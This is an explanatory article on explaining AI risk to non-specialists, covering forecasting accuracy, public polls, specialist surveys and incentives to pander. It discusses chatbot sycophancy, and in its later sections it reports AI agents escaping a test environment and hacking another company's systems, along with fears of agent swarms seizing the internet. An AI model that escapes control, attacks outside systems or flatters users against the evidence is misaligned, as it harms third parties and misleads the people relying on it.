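# Explaining AI risk to non-specialists: expert panels, community forums and the temptation to please the audience

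## What would a well-calibrated public view of AI risk be?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will cause serious harm through misuse, its own failures or its effects on society. Specialists disagree widely about how large the risk is. Most of the people it might affect are non-specialists, meaning people who do not work on AI or its risks, however well educated they are. They form their views from news stories, joint statements by experts, public meetings, online forums and chatbots. Any of these sources can inform people, but can also just repeat what they already believe.

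Explaining AI risk to non-specialists is a branch of risk communication, which also deals with vaccines, floods and nuclear waste. Communicators can easily confuse changing people's beliefs with making their judgements more accurate. A speaker who convinces an audience that AI will kill everyone has changed their beliefs, but to know whether they now judge the risk better, we need some idea of what good judgement would be. That is harder to define for AI than for most hazards.

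One difficulty is that "AI risk" covers several different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, sort the risks into three kinds. Malicious use includes scams, blackmail, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way of regaining it. Systemic risks come from widespread use, and include lost jobs and weaker independent thinking. The evidence is uneven. Fraud with AI-generated content is well documented, though nobody has good figures on how common it is. Loss of control was still a projection when the review appeared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues judged, from evidence ending before December 2025, that AI systems then lacked the necessary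 capabilities but were improving in relevant areas. Existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, is only one part of AI risk, and someone can judge it badly while judging the danger of fraud well, or the reverse.

### Calibration and the Brier score

People are well calibrated when the probabilities they state match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the things they call 70% likely do happen. Calibration applies to a set of forecasts, so a single forecast cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated.

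The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each question, take the forecast as a number between 0 and 1, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the difference. Then average over all the questions:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose someone says 70% on each of ten questions, and seven of the ten events happen. Each of those seven adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09, and each of the other three adds (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The total is 2.10, so the average, which is the score, is 0.21. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

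The person who said 70% is perfectly calibrated on these ten questions but gives no hint which seven events to expect. A better-informed forecaster calls five of the events certain and gives the other five 40%. All five "certain" events happen, as do two of the others, so this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, and scores 0.12. The better-informed forecaster has better resolution, which is the statistical term for how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that don't. Anyone who knows only that seven in ten such events happen will score 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Resolution lowers that by 0.09 for the better-informed forecaster, and poor calibration adds (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for the person who always says 50%.

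Calibration is a minimum requirement. Someone who answers "fifty-fifty" to every question about AI will be well calibrated if half of the events happen, but will still have no idea what to worry about. Ten questions are also too few to distinguish a good judge of 70% chances from a lucky one, since ten fair coin tosses give seven or more heads about one time in six.

### Why nobody can score a probability of extinction

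Suppose one person puts the chance of human extinction through AI by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 1%. Their forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives past 2100, in which case their Brier scores will be 0.01 and 0.0001. The lower score would be very weak evidence that the second person's estimate was better, since both thought survival was much more likely than extinction.

For most one-off events, we can judge a forecast by the forecaster's record on similar events. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that we can't do this for extinction through AI. An insurer can price a driver's risk because it has the records of many similar drivers, but extinction through AI has no such class of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the danger from very large asteroids without having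 watched one strike, because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can model how size relates to frequency, but no comparable theory connects present AI systems with human extinction.

A good record on everyday questions does not settle the matter either, because it is weak evidence of how well someone handles very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under the Brier score, each would have to make on the order of a trillion forecasts before the better forecaster had a 95% chance of coming out ahead. The number is so large partly because the two answer different sets of questions, and chance differences between those sets swamp the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, the gap would show much sooner. But the underlying point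 seems right. The penalty for giving a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance is only 0.0001 when the event doesn't happen, so a habit of exaggerating tiny risks barely affects a forecaster's record.

They conclude that governments should not base policy on these numbers. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, disagrees in part. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024) as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, he says that people who argue about policy already rely on forecasts, mostly unstated ones, and that writing the numbers down lets everyone see where they differ. He also concedes that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The two positions are fairly close, because a stated probability of extinction can help to locate a disagreement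 and still be useless for grading the person who states it. Surveys therefore can't show whether a citizen's estimate of "5%" is right or wrong.

### Three things one can check

Other qualities of a person's view can be checked, most directly its accuracy on questions that resolve soon. A researcher can ask people how likely an AI system is to pass a certain test by next December, then compute their Brier scores once the outcome is known. The Forecasting Research Institute did something like this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 specialists and superforecasters (people with exceptionally accurate forecasting records). By the time of the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The test does pick up real differences between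 people, since a comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a group to its 3rd percentile.

It is unclear whether those differences bear on extinction. Among the participants, the correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk by 2100 was close to zero. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule that nothing will change, partly because many of the questions concerned slow trends or rare events that did not occur. A good score over a few years may therefore reward expecting little change, which would be a mistake if AI brings a sharp break. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned of "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". In a later project, participants who were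 worried about AI and those who were sceptical began about 25 percentage points apart, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the best short-term question would on average close about one point of that gap.

We can test whether people's estimates are consistent without waiting to see what happens, by asking the same question in two forms and comparing the answers. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, they showed people from the same sample some examples of rare events, such as death by lightning (1 in 300,000), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't separate their effects. Either way, it seems unlikely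 that many respondents had a settled number in mind beforehand.

Wording affects specialists' forecasts too. In the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), some questions asked AI researchers for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, such as 50%, and others asked how likely it was within a given number of years. Both forms describe the same probability curve, yet the choice between them affected the answers to every forecasting question. The 2023 survey in the same series, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gave each respondent only one form, which can reveal inconsistency across the group but not in any one respondent. The larger weakness of this consistency test is that people can pass it and still be wrong, for example by answering "zero" when asked for a percentage and "never" when asked for a year.

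The remaining check is whether someone knows the range of specialist views and the reasons behind them. One can ask people to guess what specialists said and compare the guesses with survey results. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the median estimate of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 was 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a similar test on a related topic. Members of the public and AI researchers forecast when an AI system with subjective experience would exist, then guessed the median forecast of their own group and of the other. When the question asked for a year, the typical guess was right about the guesser's own group and too early about the other. The mean guesses were much less accurate. The public's mean guess at its own median year was 2118, when the actual median was 2050, because a few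 people gave very distant dates. Anyone running such a test therefore has to decide in advance whether to report the mean or the median.

People's understanding of the reasons behind experts' estimates is harder to grade than their knowledge of the numbers, but it probably matters more. In the project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris, worried and sceptical participants gave nearly the same probability, 88% and 90% respectively, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans across at least 95% of economically relevant fields. The worried group gave a 40% probability to a set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing. A non-specialist who knows the range of estimates but believes the sceptics think powerful AI is impossible has misunderstood the disagreement.

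The weakness of this check is that specialists may all be wrong together. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that specialists' estimates tend to be too high, since a belief that AI will transform the world is one of the things that draws people into AI research. It is also unclear whose opinion should be the standard when the medians of two well-qualified groups differ by a factor of eight. A related formal method, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. On extinction, though, forecasters could now repeat the published medians without using any judgement.

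Someone who did well on all three checks would know that AI-assisted fraud is already happening and that concern about loss of control rests on a different kind of evidence. She would have a fair sense of what AI systems are likely to do next year, would know roughly how far specialists disagree about the rest of the century and why, and would give much the same answer in odds as in percentages. She would not need to hold any particular probability of extinction. Many specialists would fall short of this standard.

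### Sycophancy, and what only resembles it

A speaker who mainly wants to be liked has little reason to help people form a well-calibrated view of AI risk. Sycophancy means shaping what one says to suit the listener's existing view or wish for approval. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) draws on research into flattery between people and finds two recurring features, an instrumental aim and a servile manner. A consultant shows both when he assures a minister that the dangers of AI are overblown in order to get his contract renewed.

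A chatbot has no motive for agreeing with people, such as wanting a contract renewed, so Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, object to calling it sycophantic. The word "sycophant" originally meant a malicious informer in ancient Greek and now means a flatterer in English, but they point out that in every sense a sycophant is a person acting for a reason. They prefer to call chatbots complacent, because developers train them on signals that favour agreement over correction, and the chatbots come to agree as a result. This rightly places responsibility on the developers. However, the missing motive makes little difference to the person reading the answer, and researchers who measure the tendency in chatbots mostly still call it sycophancy.

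A definition of sycophancy for chatbots therefore has to rest on behaviour. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions that must all be met: the user gives a cue, such as a belief or a preference; the response shifts towards it; and the shift damages "epistemic integrity", which covers grounding in evidence, honest uncertainty, and correction where it is due. If a user writes that talk of AI extinction is only marketing, a reply that builds on this premise and leaves out the worried academics who have nothing to sell meets all three conditions, even if every sentence in it is true. Warmth alone does not meet them, and neither does changing an answer because the user has produced better evidence.

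Sycophantic agreement is easy to tell from genuine agreement when there is a known right answer. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is being sycophantic, whereas agreement with a user who said 6 would be genuine. Questions about the long-run risks of AI have no known answers to check against, so they need another test. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes evaluations that keep the task fixed and vary only the opinion the user expresses. The same test works for people. We can ask whether a speaker would have given the same estimate, range and caveats to a listener with the opposite opinion.

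Tact and adapting an explanation to what the listener knows both pass the test, because neither changes the estimate of the risk. A speaker might compare the testing of AI models to drug trials for a nurse and to incident reporting for a pilot, while giving both the same account of the danger. Simplification is harder to judge, since every short explanation leaves things out. Omitting a point because it is difficult is fine, but omitting it because this listener would not like to hear it is sycophantic, and an observer may not be able to tell which reason the speaker had. Researchers have the same trouble with chatbots. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that the field has not clearly separated sycophancy from personalisation, and Li and colleagues have so far tested their rule on only 48 items.

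Depending on the audience, sycophancy can produce inflation, which presents a risk as larger than the evidence and the range of specialist opinion support, or dismissal, which presents it as smaller. Imagine a speaker who privately puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 3%. She could please investors in AI companies by telling them that the whole thing is science fiction, and please frightened activists by telling them that their children will probably not grow up. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate of doom has become a way of signalling identity and commitment. In such company, a speaker can ingratiate herself by giving a frightening number.

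The size of a speaker's risk estimate does not show whether the speaker is pandering. The same alarm would hardly flatter the investors, so in front of them it would be an error or a scare tactic. Detecting pandering requires comparing what the speaker tells different audiences, which few listeners can do. Events will not expose it either. Someone can adjust the probability of extinction to suit each audience for an entire career, whereas a weather forecaster who promised sunshine to every picnicker would lose her reputation within a month.

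## What does the public believe now, and how does it differ from specialists?

Most Americans are worried that AI might threaten human survival. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026), 38% of adults were very concerned and another 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", while 11% were not concerned at all. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it. British opinion looks similar. In a YouGov poll of 1,287 UK adults in December 2025, 75% were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity.

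However, extinction is rarely people's main worry about AI. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. On 9–13 October, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 US adults about possible consequences of AI's growth. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, and 33% of human extinction. This order roughly matches the evidence, which is much stronger for crime with AI than for extinction.

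In Britain, too, seven in ten people were worried about the economic effects of AI and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest, according to an April survey reported in King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026). People are more pessimistic about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the October poll for ABC, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society, but respondents split almost evenly (50% to 49%) on whether it was good or bad for them personally. In an Associated Press-NORC poll that month, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% found it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

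### How the question shapes the answer

The share of people who fear extinction through AI depends so heavily on the question asked that no single figure can be given. In a poll for the news organisation Politico, the London research firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults on 13–15 September how large the risk was. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports the results, and Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the full range of answers. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026), written for the news site Semafor, describes another September poll, in which 1,502 registered voters said which of 13 issues they cared about. The table compares these results with those from Quinnipiac and ABC, and with the median from the 2022 forecasting tournament's survey of college graduates.

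| What people had to judge | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| How concerned they were that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| How large the risk was that AI would destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate, 15% very small, 7% none, 15% unsure | Interfax |
| How high the risk of human extinction was, among other risks of AI | 33% high | The Pulse of NH |
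| The probability of extinction through AI by 2100 | Median of 2% | 2022 tournament's survey of graduates |
| Which of 13 issues they cared about | AI came last | Gold |

One person could give nearly all of these answers, even though they look contradictory. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may well be very concerned about it because the loss would be so great. She may also call it a moderate risk and care more about food prices when she votes.

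A question about concern will almost always produce the largest number. The phrase "could potentially" hedges twice, so people can say they are concerned without thinking the event at all likely. Politico asked about the risk itself, but "moderate" has no fixed meaning and sits in the middle of the scale, where people without a firm view tend to end up. Headlines that more than half of Americans see a real risk of AI destroying humanity depend on counting the 26% who chose "moderate". The Romanian news channel Digi24 reported that more than half of adults in each of six countries (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany) see at least a moderate risk, and that finding also depends on the "moderate" answers. Without them, 37% of Americans called the risk significant or thought the outcome almost certain. That is close to the 33% who called it high a month later, so the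 two polls' results may be closer than their headlines suggest.

The median of 2% is compatible with a sizeable minority expecting the worst, because a median doesn't depend on how extreme the highest answers are. It comes from graduates who answered several years before the other polls, so wording can't explain the whole difference. The estimate also depends heavily on the answer format, since people from the same sample gave far lower answers in odds.

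A 2023 YouGov survey gives another reason for caution about such questions. Asked how likely various things were to wipe out humanity, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to do so, but 25% said the same of an alien invasion. Presumably few of that 25% worry much about aliens. Many people seem willing to call almost any catastrophe "somewhat likely" when a pollster suggests it, so part of the 44% probably reflects the form of the question.

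People have to be more selective when a survey limits how many answers they can pick. When YouGov first asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or artificial intelligence. By 2023 the share had risen to 15%, still a small minority (YouGov, 2023).

AI's rank among public concerns depends on what people are asked to rank. AI came last among the issues in the Semafor poll, but it is near the top in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), which reports on a survey of fears by Chapman University. In that survey, AI harming the political process came third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy came seventh. People can fear many things at once, whereas political issues compete for attention. Chapman's items also tie AI to politics and the economy, which people already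 worry about. The Semafor result is somewhat more credible because the poll was for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, and such a group is unlikely to have wanted AI to rank last.

A writer could reassure or alarm an audience by quoting different results from the same survey, without misreporting any of them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% agreed that it would make life worse. But 70% also agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 52% agreed that it would have valuable ones.

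### What moved after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and hacked into another company's systems. In September, people inside the AI industry issued a series of public warnings. Only questions that pollsters had also asked before these events can help show whether they changed public opinion, but Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable data on opinions about AI is rare.

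Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) has one of the better data series on public opinion. The share of US adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The latest survey took place in June 2026, just before the first incident. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 46% to 56% among Democrats and fell from 59% to 49% among Republicans, so the overall share barely changed.

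The parties also seem to have switched places on whether AI threatens humanity. Papadopoulos (2023), in *61% of Americans believe AI threatens civilization, reveals new poll*, reported that 70% of Donald Trump's voters and 60% of Joe Biden's agreed that AI could threaten humankind. In the October 2026 poll for ABC, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. The questions differ, so the levels are not comparable across the two polls.

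Public concern about AI can also decline. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 Americans surveyed by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race. YouGov reported 43% from a smaller sample that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording.

The evidence on whether Americans and Britons became more negative about AI over the summer of 2026 is mixed. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. If the August sample was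 about as large, a gap of up to nearly four points could arise by chance. But YouGov titled its September findings *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. Perhaps people became more worried about particular dangers while their overall opinion of AI hardly changed.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has the best design for detecting change because the same 1,241 people answered in both February–March and June–July, which removes much of the noise that comes from drawing a new sample. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, which chance could easily explain. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, far more than would be likely by chance.

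The rise in opposition to data centres also shows why timing does not prove cause. It happened before the insiders' warnings in September, but if Annenberg's second wave had been in late September, many commentators would have credited those warnings with the change. Other possible causes that autumn included the midterm election campaign, growing local disputes over data centres, and President Trump's claim that the warnings about AI were a hoax, which may have moved his supporters and opponents in opposite directions.

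The Reuters/Ipsos poll had no comparison group. In it, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown. Comparing them with the rest would not isolate the effect of the news, since people who follow stories about AI probably already differed from the others.

Asking people why they changed their behaviour is not much better. In a September poll reported in LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*, almost one in four British adults said the warnings had made them use AI less or give it up. But people easily accept a cause that a pollster offers them, and in the United States the share of adults who used AI almost every day had already fallen from 22% to 16% between Annenberg's two waves. To measure the warnings' effect, researchers would have to show them to a randomly chosen group and withhold them from everyone else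 in the study.

### Specialists on the same questions

In *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do, such as "creates many jobs" and "considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of these on six-point scales for likelihood within ten years, personal risk, usefulness and overall value. On average, the experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did, and viewed them more favourably.

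Brauner and colleagues also worked out how far perceived risk and perceived benefit counted towards the overall verdict. For the public, risk had half the weight of benefit, and for the experts it had a third. If we treat the verdict as a simple weighted sum, then

overall value = constant + b × (benefit − w × risk),

where b is a positive number and w is 1/2 for the public and 1/3 for the experts. When a development becomes one point riskier, members of the public need half a point of extra benefit to think as well of it as before, while experts need only a third of a point. So two people could agree exactly on how risky and how useful an AI doctor would be and still disagree about whether to welcome it. It is also worth noticing that the public, for all its worries, gave benefits more weight than risks.

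The 119 experts each rated 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement received only about 25 expert ratings, compared with roughly 235 from the public. The averages over all the statements are therefore more reliable than the comparison on any one of them.

Pew ran a larger comparison in 2024, published in 2025, of 5,410 US adults and 1,013 US-based experts who had taken part in AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. On employment, 39% of the experts and 64% of the public expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. The two groups were much closer on regulation, where a little over half of each worried more that the government would do too little than too much.

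The evidence is mixed on a popular explanation for such gaps, that the public does not know AI well enough. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told Politico, according to Digi24, that most people have not felt the benefits of AI but have heard many frightening stories about it. He expects people's experience of the benefits to catch up with their fears. Consistent with this explanation, 54% of people in Annenberg's summer survey who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. On extinction, however, YouGov found the opposite in 2023, when 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Familiarity may reassure people about AI in general but not about its most extreme risk. It is also possible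 that people who already like AI use it more.

When the public disagrees with specialists, the public is sometimes mistaken. In the 2022 tournament, educated members of the public did much worse than specialists on the questions that had resolved, which is a reason to trust specialists' short-run forecasts more. But in the Aachen study, participants rated the risk to themselves, so an illustrator who fears for her income and a computer science professor who doesn't could both be right. They also weigh risk and benefit differently because they have different values, and no future event will prove either weighting wrong.

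Knowing how AI systems work is also different from knowing how they will affect society. A labour economist may be a better guide to jobs than a computer scientist, but Pew selected its experts through AI conferences. Enthusiasts for a technology are more likely to make a career of it, so we should expect specialists to be more hopeful than the public even if their expertise had taught them nothing about its effects. The selection effect that Narayanan and Kapoor suspect could inflate specialists' estimates of both the benefits and the dangers.

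In the 2022 surveys, the graduates' median estimate of the probability of extinction was higher than the superforecasters' but lower than the AI specialists'. The public seems more alarmed than AI specialists when researchers ask about risk in general, but slightly less alarmed when they ask for the probability of extinction.

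## Why do people who speak about AI risk tell audiences what they want to hear?

A speaker can gain trust by agreeing with an audience even if nobody in the audience wants flattery. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) explains how this happens to news outlets. Readers who can't check a story judge the outlet by how plausible the story sounds, and a story sounds more plausible when it fits what they already believe. An outlet that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' views. *Spin Cycle*, Chicago Booth's summary of the research, points out that this can happen even if readers don't want their beliefs confirmed and reporters have no views to promote.

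An example simpler than their model shows how much agreeing with an audience can help a speaker's credibility. Suppose an audience hears 200 speakers, each discussing a different AI risk that the audience is 80% sure is serious. The audience knows that 100 of the speakers are reliable, which here means always right, and 100 are guessers, who are right half the time, but it doesn't know which are which. It expects 80 of the reliable speakers and 50 of the guessers to say "serious". So 80 of the 130 who say it are reliable, or 62%. Only 20 of the 70 who say "not serious" are reliable, or 29%. Before the talks, the audience gave each speaker a 50% chance of being reliable. It now trusts the speakers who agreed with it more and the others less, although nobody has checked who was right.

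If p is the audience's probability that the risk is serious, the general formulas are:

chance of being reliable after saying "serious" = p / (p + ½)

chance of being reliable after saying "not serious" = (1 − p) / (1 − p + ½)

| How sure the audience is that the risk is serious | Speaker's perceived reliability after "serious" | After "not serious" |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |
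| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 20% | 29% | 62% |

A sceptical audience, one that is only 20% sure the risk is serious, rewards reassurance instead of alarm. A speaker who cares only about her reputation would therefore use the same evidence to alarm believers and reassure sceptics. As an audience becomes more certain, the penalty for disagreeing with it also grows faster than the reward for agreeing. Agreeing with a group that is 95% sure helps her credibility little more than agreeing with one that is 80% sure, but disagreeing with the surer group nearly destroys it.

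An audience that trusts a dissenter less is applying the rules of probability correctly to what it knows, even though it learns more from her. If speakers report honestly, hearing "serious" raises the audience's belief that the risk is serious from 80% to 92%, while hearing "not serious" lowers it to 57%.

Speakers are less tempted to pander when the truth is likely to come out. Suppose a speaker is certain that the risk is not serious. If she says so and is proved right, her perceived reliability rises to 67%, but if she says "serious" and is proved wrong, it falls to zero. With the audience that is 80% sure the risk is serious, honesty is better for her reputation on average once the chance of the truth emerging is above about one in three. Gentzkow and Shapiro similarly predict less bias when consumers receive independent evidence, and find that competition between independently owned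 outlets can reduce it. The chance of the truth emerging may well be high enough for a claim about what AI systems will do next year, but it will not be for a claim about extinction by 2100.

Suspicious listeners can also remove the reward. The 62% figure applies when guessers say "serious" only half the time. If guessers have learned to echo the audience and say it 80% of the time, they say it as often as reliable speakers do, so listeners can no longer use it to judge who is reliable. By then, however, half the speakers are only repeating the audience's opinion.

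### Companies, campaigners and journalists

In September 2026, many people seem to have judged a warning about AI by what they already thought of the person giving it. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems that summer. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that readers who consider Amodei the good man of AI would find the essay responsible, while those who consider him a huckster would find more salesmanship. According to Social Europe (2026), President Trump rejected new guardrails as a constraint that would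 benefit China, and Chinese officials called the proposal an attempt to contain China.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, in what might be the largest such sale in history. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reported speculation that the warning could lower the company's valuation or delay the sale. Either outcome would count against the idea that the warning was meant to please investors. But Karpf, who thinks Amodei is sincere, argues that the essay's proposals all benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require its rivals to adopt tests and audits it already carries out. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) adds that the only step Anthropic promised to take alone was to let outsiders inspect it, while slowing down depended on others. A company talks to investors, regulators,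 customers and possible recruits at once, so it is hard to tell which of them a warning was meant to please.

The motive is a little easier to see in a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public that year because "everything happening with safety" made it a bad moment. But as the Hindustan Times noted, OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before the following year. Altman got credit for prudence, and the company probably gave up nothing.

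A better test would be to compare what company staff say in public with what they say in private. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and claimed to have seen the difference. In posts reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If so, they were playing down their fear in public to avoid looking odd. But Coxon named nobody, and this is one man's testimony. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on making AI systems act as intended, replied that Coxon was correct about what people there believed. That supports the claim that the fear is real, but Hubinger said so publicly, so he is not an example of a senior researcher hiding it.

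Outsiders with access to AI companies could supply some of the independent evidence that discourages slanted reporting. Amodei proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. According to Infobae, Anthropic could remove sensitive information from the evaluators' published findings but could not delete a finding because it was unfavourable. Karpf expects the arrangement to fail unless governments enforce it. He thinks evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and earn a fraction of their pay would end up applying for jobs there. That would give the evaluators their own reason to please the company.

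Campaigners need politicians, who may prefer a mild message, and supporters, who may prefer a strong one. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes this pressure on SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised the drafters to say explicitly that AI threatens human extinction. They chose a milder text, the legislature weakened it further, and the governor vetoed it. A friend of his who helped write the bill concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial. Soares thought it had been too timid. He argued that politicians took it for ordinary regulation of a growing industry, and that annual reports were an odd demand from people who expect everyone to die. He admits that the episode fits both views.

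Soares had an audience to please as well. He ends his essay by asking readers to preorder his book, "at the risk of pandering", and tells them there is a real chance that politicians will take the danger seriously by the end of the year. Readers who already shared his fears presumably welcomed that news. He may have believed every word, but the passage shows that someone who urges others to risk disapproval can still depend on the approval of his own side.

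Journalists have to attract and keep readers. Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006) describes a study by Gentzkow and Shapiro, who counted how often American newspapers used phrases typical of one political party, such as "personal accounts" for a proposed change to state pensions. They compared each paper's slant with political donations in the areas it served, and found evidence that papers fit their slant to their customers. The study was about party politics, so it doesn't show whether papers do the same with AI.

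The coverage of Coxon shows how selective quotation can exaggerate a risk even when every quotation is accurate. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reported both statements and remarked that "the extinction line is the one that traveled", but its own headline used that line. People who read only headlines would have learned the most frightening part of Coxon's view without the statement about current models that explained it.

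Audiences sometimes ask for alarm directly. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) recalls that a listener to his technology podcast rebuked him for not speaking up for ordinary people who are terrified of AI. He did not give way. In the same article, he called anxiety about AI rational but described the public conversation of the previous ten days as "absurd and irresponsible". That criticism may itself have pleased readers who were tired of the warnings.

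### Why scientists may understate a danger

Academics depend on the good opinion of other academics, who tend to distrust dramatic claims. In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that climate scientists therefore "err on the side of least drama". Shared values such as restraint and scepticism lead scientists to demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. In the reputation model's terms, a scientist's audience thinks the dramatic answer is unlikely.

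The evidence comes partly from comparing forecasts with measurements. In 2001, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year on average. From 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. The IPCC's first report, however, had projected more warming and a faster rise in sea level than occurred, and Brysse and colleagues had only a few forecasts to compare. A reviewer for Science Feedback, a website where scientists check claims in the media, rejected a newspaper article's stronger claim that climate scientists had completely underestimated the pace of change, saying that their projections had been broadly consistent since at least the 1980s.

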